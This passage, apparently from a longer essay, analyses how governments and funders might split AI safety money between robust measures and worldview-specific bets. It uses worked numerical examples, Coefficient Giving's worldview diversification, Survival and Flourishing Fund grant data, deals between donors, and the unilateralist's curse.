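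Smaller versions of Plan A would keep much of its value, according to two of its co-authors. Ryan Greenblatt calls the plan "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation" and says that verification and strong transparency would help a lot. The other said in a reply to *Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan would still work acceptably without the ban on open models and with much more private use of AI. Kokotajlo now favours starting with domestic measures. One measure on the co-authors' list would make companies devote, for example, 80% of their computing power to customers and only 20% to research. Because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, he expects slower American research to slow China too.

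These cuts are useful concessions to people who expect AI to be normal, but governments can't safely drop some parts on their own. A deal that let computing power accumulate without a credible threat to destroy it would leave all of that computing power, Davidson's "dry tinder", in place. A deal that drops the threat should therefore also drop the build-up.

The other way to shrink the bet is to make it conditional, much as a government can prepare now and act on a warning. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't know which of the two worlds he lives in. Mowshowitz quotes his proposal that both camps agree on triggers in advance, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Sceptics could accept because they expect nothing to happen, and worriers because they expect the opposite. One sceptical reader of Astral Codex Ten offered his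 own list:

- AI pushes annual economic growth above 10%.
- Unemployment caused by AI exceeds 20%.
- AI creates a proven security threat far beyond Mythos, such as a bioweapon developed in a laboratory.

Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because people have already passed several supposed red lines without much thought. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the economic triggers could also come too late. He complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, so AI could be doing most AI research while growth and unemployment still looked ordinary. A trigger based on how much AI research is automated would give an earlier warning. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable AI to have slow effects, so on their view that trigger could easily raise a false alarm.

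## When a portfolio should include bets that only some worldviews favour

Governments that can't agree on when to slow AI down can still fund research that each camp wants, because a budget is much easier to divide than a law. Private donors can do the same. Any funder can split its money between robust measures and worldview-specific bets instead of choosing one.

### How to split a budget

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has 10 units of money. A unit spent on robust work is worth 2 under every worldview, while a unit spent on a bet is worth 30 if one particular worldview is right and nothing otherwise. If returns are constant, so that the last unit does as much good as the first, the bet has an expected value of 30p per unit, where p is the funder's credence in that worldview. To maximise expected value, the funder would put the whole budget into the bet if p is above about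 6.7% and into robust work if p is below that, so a rise in credence from 6% to 7% would move the whole budget from robust work to the bet.

Returns usually diminish, because funders pay for the best projects first. Let r be the money for robust work and b the money for the bet:

expected value = 2 ln(1 + r) + 30p ln(1 + b), where r + b = 10

The logarithm (ln) makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The funder should move money towards whichever option has the higher marginal expected value, meaning the value of one more unit, until the two are equal:

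2 / (1 + r) = 30p / (1 + b)

which gives r = 24 / (2 + 30p) − 1.

| Credence | Robust work | Bet | Expected value of this split | Loss from funding robust work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4 | 0.6 | 4.8 | under 1% |
| 5% | 5.9 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 24% |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 15.4 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 9.6 | 36.1 | 87% |

Both options get some money at any credence between about 0.6% and 73%. Splitting the money also reduces the expected value lost when people disagree. If a person with 5% credence and a person with 20% credence share a budget and divide it evenly, the first loses less than 1% of the expected value of their preferred split, and the second loses 7%.

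However, diminishing returns can offset only a limited gap between the options. In this example, an option's first unit is worth 11 times as much as its last, so if one option's first unit is worth more than 11 times the other's, the whole budget should go to that option.

How quickly returns diminish also matters. *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* models a person preparing for several futures, only one of which will happen. The payoff is the square root of the effort spent on that future, so the best plan divides effort in proportion to the square of each probability. With two futures at 80% and 20%, the likelier one gets 94% of the effort. If the payoff were the logarithm of the effort, the likelier one would get 80%.

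All these figures are for a bet that wastes money but does no other harm if its worldview is wrong. If each unit spent also did one unit of harm in that case, the best amount to spend would fall from 8 to about 4.4 at 20% credence, and from 4.1 to 0.3 at 5%.

### Splitting money without credences

Some people want to diversify even if returns are constant, and regard diminishing returns as a way of avoiding the harder philosophical question. Minimax regret, the rule that keeps the largest possible shortfall as small as possible, does divide the money. Suppose the bet could be worth anything from 0 to 30 per unit and the other work anything from 0 to 2. If the bet gets a share s of the budget, the largest regret per unit of budget is 30(1 − s) when the bet turns out best and 2s when the other work does. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

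30(1 − s) = 2s, so s = 30 / 32, or 94%

When no option can do harm and any might prove worthless, each gets a share of the money in proportion to its best-case value. If the bet could also do harm, with a worst-case value of −10 per unit, its share would fall to 71%.

The result is hardly cautious, since 94% of the money goes to a bet that might achieve nothing, regardless of how likely it is to succeed. The shares also depend on best cases that nobody can estimate well, so supporters of a cause could claim more money just by imagining a better outcome. Someone also has to decide which possibilities are too remote to count, because there is presumably some tiny chance that funding an opera house prevents human extinction.

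In a simulation with two causes of uncertain value, the funder was risk-averse, so that extra good counted for less the more good the funder had already done. The simulation worked out the best split for such a funder and compared three simpler rules with it, 1,000 times over:

- Giving everything to the cause with the higher average value was closest to the best split most often, but had the largest average squared error.
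- Dividing money in proportion to each cause's near-best case (its 95th percentile) came second on both measures.
- Dividing money in proportion to average value was closest least often, but had the smallest average squared error.

This is some support for diversifying if one mainly wants to avoid large mistakes, but the ranking of the rules changed with the assumptions. With little risk aversion, going all in had a smaller error than the other two rules. When the 80th percentile counted as the near-best case, the second rule did much better than the other two.

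Risk aversion needs an ethical defence. It makes sense for a person buying apples, who enjoys the tenth less than the first, but the tenth person a charity helps gains as much as the first did. Suppose a donor can choose between a 60% chance of helping two people and the certainty of helping one of them, picked by a coin toss. Both people prefer the first option, which gives each a 60% chance of help instead of 50%, yet a sufficiently risk-averse donor chooses the second. Risk neutrality also has odd results, since a risk-neutral person would pay any price for a gamble with an infinite expected value, however unlikely the large prizes. Still, the objection to risk aversion seems right about a funder who diversifies only because they dislike failing, since that preference reduces the help other people can expect.

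### Worldview diversification at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In 2016 it named its approach "worldview diversification", which means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind several worldviews.

Its main example was farm animals. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that a malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages could do the equivalent for a hen for about one cent. The campaigns would then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if hens matter as much as people, and none if hens don't matter at all. Almost any exact moral weight for hens would favour giving all the money to either the malaria charity or the campaigns.

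Open Philanthropy's reply was based partly on diminishing returns. It guessed that in many causes, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves 5 in the best one and 1 in any other. Spending everything on the best one then achieves 10, while an even division achieves 14. If the same curve holds throughout, the best division gives just over half the budget to the best worldview and achieves about 15.7. Open Philanthropy also imagined people with different values agreeing, before any of them knew who would be rich, that whoever ended up with the money would spend some of it on the others' causes. And it wanted experienced staff in several fields in case it changed its mind.

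Coefficient Giving now gives most weight to a different reason. Its *Worldview Diversification* argues that some values share no common scale, so nobody can calculate which worldview has the highest expected value. Suppose a funder is 50% confident that a hen counts for 1% of a human and 50% confident that it counts for nothing. A hen is then worth 0.5% of a human on average. But if the funder measures value in hens, a human is worth either 100 hens or an unlimited number, so the average is unlimited and no number of hens can outweigh one human. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the choice of unit changes the result. Coefficient Giving accepts that its approach will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

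That argument is weaker within AI policy. The organisation's four worldviews concern global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals, and AI safety falls mostly under catastrophic risks. Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree mainly about facts, to which people can assign credences. Incommensurable values are involved when someone weighs personal freedom against a risk of extinction. But the case for funding both camps' projects depends mostly on diminishing returns and on keeping options open.

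In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere objects to giving each cause a fixed amount every year. Suppose that in the first year, moving $1 million from cause B to cause A would gain 10 units of good in A and lose 2 in B. The next year, A has fewer good projects, and moving $1 million back would gain 3 units in B and lose only 5 in A. A funder who made both moves would spend the same total and end up 5 units ahead in A and 1 ahead in B, but fixed yearly budgets rule out these moves.

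Sempere suggests either allowing trades of money between worldviews or estimating how much progress in one cause is worth in another. He prefers the estimates and thinks better ones would cost a large foundation less than $10 million, though he admits that current methods are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. His argument refutes rigid annual budgets but not diversification itself. A funder can avoid much of the problem by saving money for a better year or lending it between causes, without deciding how to value a hen's welfare against other causes.

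### How AI safety funders divide their money

None of the main AI safety funders seems to publish how much it spends on broadly supported work and how much on narrower bets. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest partly based on guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at $400 million in 2025 and projects about $1 billion for 2026, more than half of the total it lists. Coefficient Giving's decisions therefore determine much of the field's portfolio. AI is only one of its causes, and according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, global health has received the largest share of the more than $4 billion that Tuna and Moskovitz have given away.

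The best public evidence comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a much smaller funder that mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It puts the rule of equal marginal values into practice by asking evaluators to state how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant. It also runs separate tracks for evaluators who care especially about freedom or fairness. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that some values are hard to represent through bipartisan consensus "even if everyone would benefit from them", which is close to the selection claim.

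The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* breaks down $34.3 million by who recommended it:

| Recommended by | Amount |
|---|---|
| Main Track (six evaluators) | $15.0 million |
| Freedom Track (three) | $14.0 million |
| Fairness Track (three) | $1.8 million |
| An average of all the evaluators' valuations | $3.6 million |

Only about a tenth of the money followed the average, and about two-thirds of the listed grants received none of that money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, received 97% of its $1.6 million from the Freedom Track. An applicant here needs strong support from somebody, while a veto rule would require everyone to accept it.

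But these figures are weak evidence that averaging works against bold bets. Tallinn decides how far to rely on each evaluator and on the average, so the small total partly reflects his choice. Two of the six Main Track evaluators lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and may have had to stay out of that decision. SecureDNA also received nothing under the average, even though its screening of synthetic DNA orders would appeal to people with many different worldviews. All the evaluators worked within a fairly narrow field. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

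Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, worries that new donors will put a lot of money into "legible, safe choices" and miss strange or small opportunities. Lightcone Commons is a new platform where each funder states how it values extra money for each project, and the funders take turns paying for the best one left. Mowshowitz has an interest in the platform's success, since its evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, but the design lets a project go ahead when only one funder is convinced of it.

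AI companies sometimes fund work outside their main plan too. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI wants to support work that would still be useful if today's main methods failed on more advanced systems. This is a bet that only some worldviews favour, though a small one for a company of OpenAI's size.

The source of the money can also distort a portfolio. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of donations depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to such a fall. One person Chen consulted passed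 on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had disappointed. That is reasonable for someone who fears only superintelligence. But protecting hospitals from cyberattacks and elections from manipulation would still be worthwhile if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and donors would have less money for it after a crash. Funders who take that possibility seriously should pay for some of this work, or sell some shares, before they know how AI will turn out.

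### Bets that cancel each other and deals between worldviews

The budget example treats each option's value as independent of the other's, which is often wrong in politics. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* proposes giving each cause money in proportion to the probability that it is the best one. In the earlier three-world example, wide release was best in the normal world and the verified slowdown was best in the other two. At credences of 50%, 30% and 20%, this rule would split the money equally between campaigns for wide release and campaigns for the slowdown, and give nothing to transparency, which is never best. The two campaigns would spend much of their money opposing each other.

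People in this position can gain by trading. In a standard example, a donor who supports gun rights and a donor who supports gun control notice that their gifts cancel out, so both give to a poverty charity instead. Supporters of open models and supporters of a slowdown could likewise put their money into transparency. Using the earlier numbers, a person with a 20% credence in superintelligence values the slowdown at 9.5 and the transparency rule at 2.5. That person should accept a deal that secures the rule unless campaigning would raise the chance of a slowdown by more than about 26 percentage points. This is a good argument for robust measures because it doesn't depend on anyone being cautious.

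Worldviews could make other kinds of deal:

- A compromise, in which both fund a project that is neither's favourite. If each has $100 and returns are constant, $200 for the shared project beats $100 for a favourite only if the shared project does at least half as much good per dollar. Diminishing returns raise that bar.
- An offset, in which a worldview keeps its favourite project but pays to reduce the harm that others see in it. A backer of open models could fund defences against their misuse.
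- A loan or wager, in which the worldview that expects superintelligence soon spends more now and repays the other later if it was wrong.

The wager looks particularly attractive for AI. Suppose one side thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and the other thinks 10%. The first side borrows $1 million from the second now and promises to repay $3 million in 2035 only if superintelligence hasn't arrived. The lender expects to get back $2.7 million on average. The borrower expects to repay $1.5 million on average, and would owe the money only in a world where it needs it less.

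But the borrower may be unwilling or unable to pay. By 2035, another emergency may seem more important to it than an old promise. If its wealth is in AI shares, it could also be poor in the same world where the debt falls due. A single foundation can enforce such a deal between its own programmes. Separate donors could put the money in trust, but the borrower would then have less to spend now.

### Risks that one actor imposes on everyone

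A wasted grant mostly costs the funder, but some bets put everybody at risk. Suppose ten developers each consider releasing a model openly, and release would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this, there is a 65% chance that at least one releases it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if all ten reason carefully, the developer that most overestimates the value of release decides the outcome for everyone.

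Giving each developer a veto risks the opposite error, blocking a beneficial release. If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a release harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one will veto it. Majority voting would prevent nearly all errors of both kinds in this example. In practice, developers share information and commercial incentives, so their errors tend to coincide. A vote among developers alone also leaves out most of the people at risk.

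Grants can have this problem too. Forbes India recounts that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI presented itself as strongly focused on safety. Someone who thinks OpenAI later sped up a dangerous race could think the grant harmed everyone, including people whose worldview never favoured it.

Assuming constant returns is particularly dangerous here. Consider a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Its expected value is 1.02 times the present value, so anyone who strictly maximises expected value would accept it. Accepting ten times in a row raises expected value by about 22% and leaves a 0.12% chance that anything survives. A funder can reasonably take many long shots when the world can try something else after each failure, but not when a failure could rule out any further attempts.

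### One donor and a whole field

A small donor faces nearly constant returns, because a few thousand dollars hardly changes how much good the next dollar does. Coefficient Giving therefore thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area, even though it diversifies its own giving.

What a small donor should fund depends on what others already fund. Suppose a field spends 9 of the 10 units in the budget example on robust work and 1 on the bet. For someone with 20% credence in the worldview that favours the bet, the next unit is worth 0.2 in robust work and 3 in the bet, so a small donor should give everything to the bet. At 5% credence, the next unit is still worth 0.75 in the bet, and the bet remains the better choice down to a credence of about 1.3%. People who disagree greatly about the ideal portfolio can therefore agree on where the next dollar should go. If the field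 spent 1 unit on robust work and 9 on the bet, a small donor with 20% credence should give everything to robust work.

This assumes that larger funders don't react. If one of them withdraws a dollar from the bet for each dollar the donor adds, the donor has in effect paid for whatever the larger funder buys instead. Small donors are more useful where big institutions can't give. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* points to partisan organisations and political candidates that can't accept certain institutional money.

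A donor who looks only at grant totals might think a research area is more neglected than it is. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. AI companies also fund this research themselves.

Organisations may need to specialise even if the field shouldn't. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that American AI safety groups have committed too heavily to one political strategy. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft federal bill, prominent groups rejected it because it would have blocked some state laws, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. The groups expected a better offer later, and had allied themselves with unions and child safety groups that would never have traded those state laws for a federal one. Leicht, who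 liked the draft, doesn't blame any single organisation for making a bet, but he wants more organisations making different bets.

The groups' bet has partly succeeded, since Trahan's rewritten bill would leave stricter state laws in place, but Congress has passed neither version. Another group lobbying for a deal that traded some state powers for federal audits would have been a useful hedge, provided the two efforts didn't cancel each other out.

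### Conditions for including a bet

A worldview-specific bet belongs in a portfolio if it meets these conditions:

1. At current funding levels, the next dollar spent on it has a higher expected value than the next dollar spent on the work it would displace.
2. That estimate subtracts the harm the bet would do if its worldview is wrong, and allows for the tendency of speculative estimates to be too high.
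3. Nobody else would have paid for it anyway.
4. It doesn't undo other work in the portfolio, unless it is worth more than what it undoes.
5. If it could do serious and irreversible harm to other people, its backers don't decide alone.

The first four conditions follow from expected value, so people with different credences will apply them differently. The fifth is partly a safeguard against error by the most optimistic person and partly a moral limit on imposing risks. Someone who strictly maximises expected value might reject the moral limit but should still want the safeguard.

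Research on verifying a slowdown can meet all five conditions even for someone who thinks superintelligence soon is very unlikely, because it costs little, does little harm if nobody uses it and has few other funders. A campaign for the slowdown itself needs a realistic chance of success and a higher credence that superintelligence is coming soon, and it makes little sense in a portfolio that also funds a campaign against the slowdown. Openly releasing a leading model without consulting anyone outside the company fails the fifth condition, even if the developer estimates that the release has high expected value.
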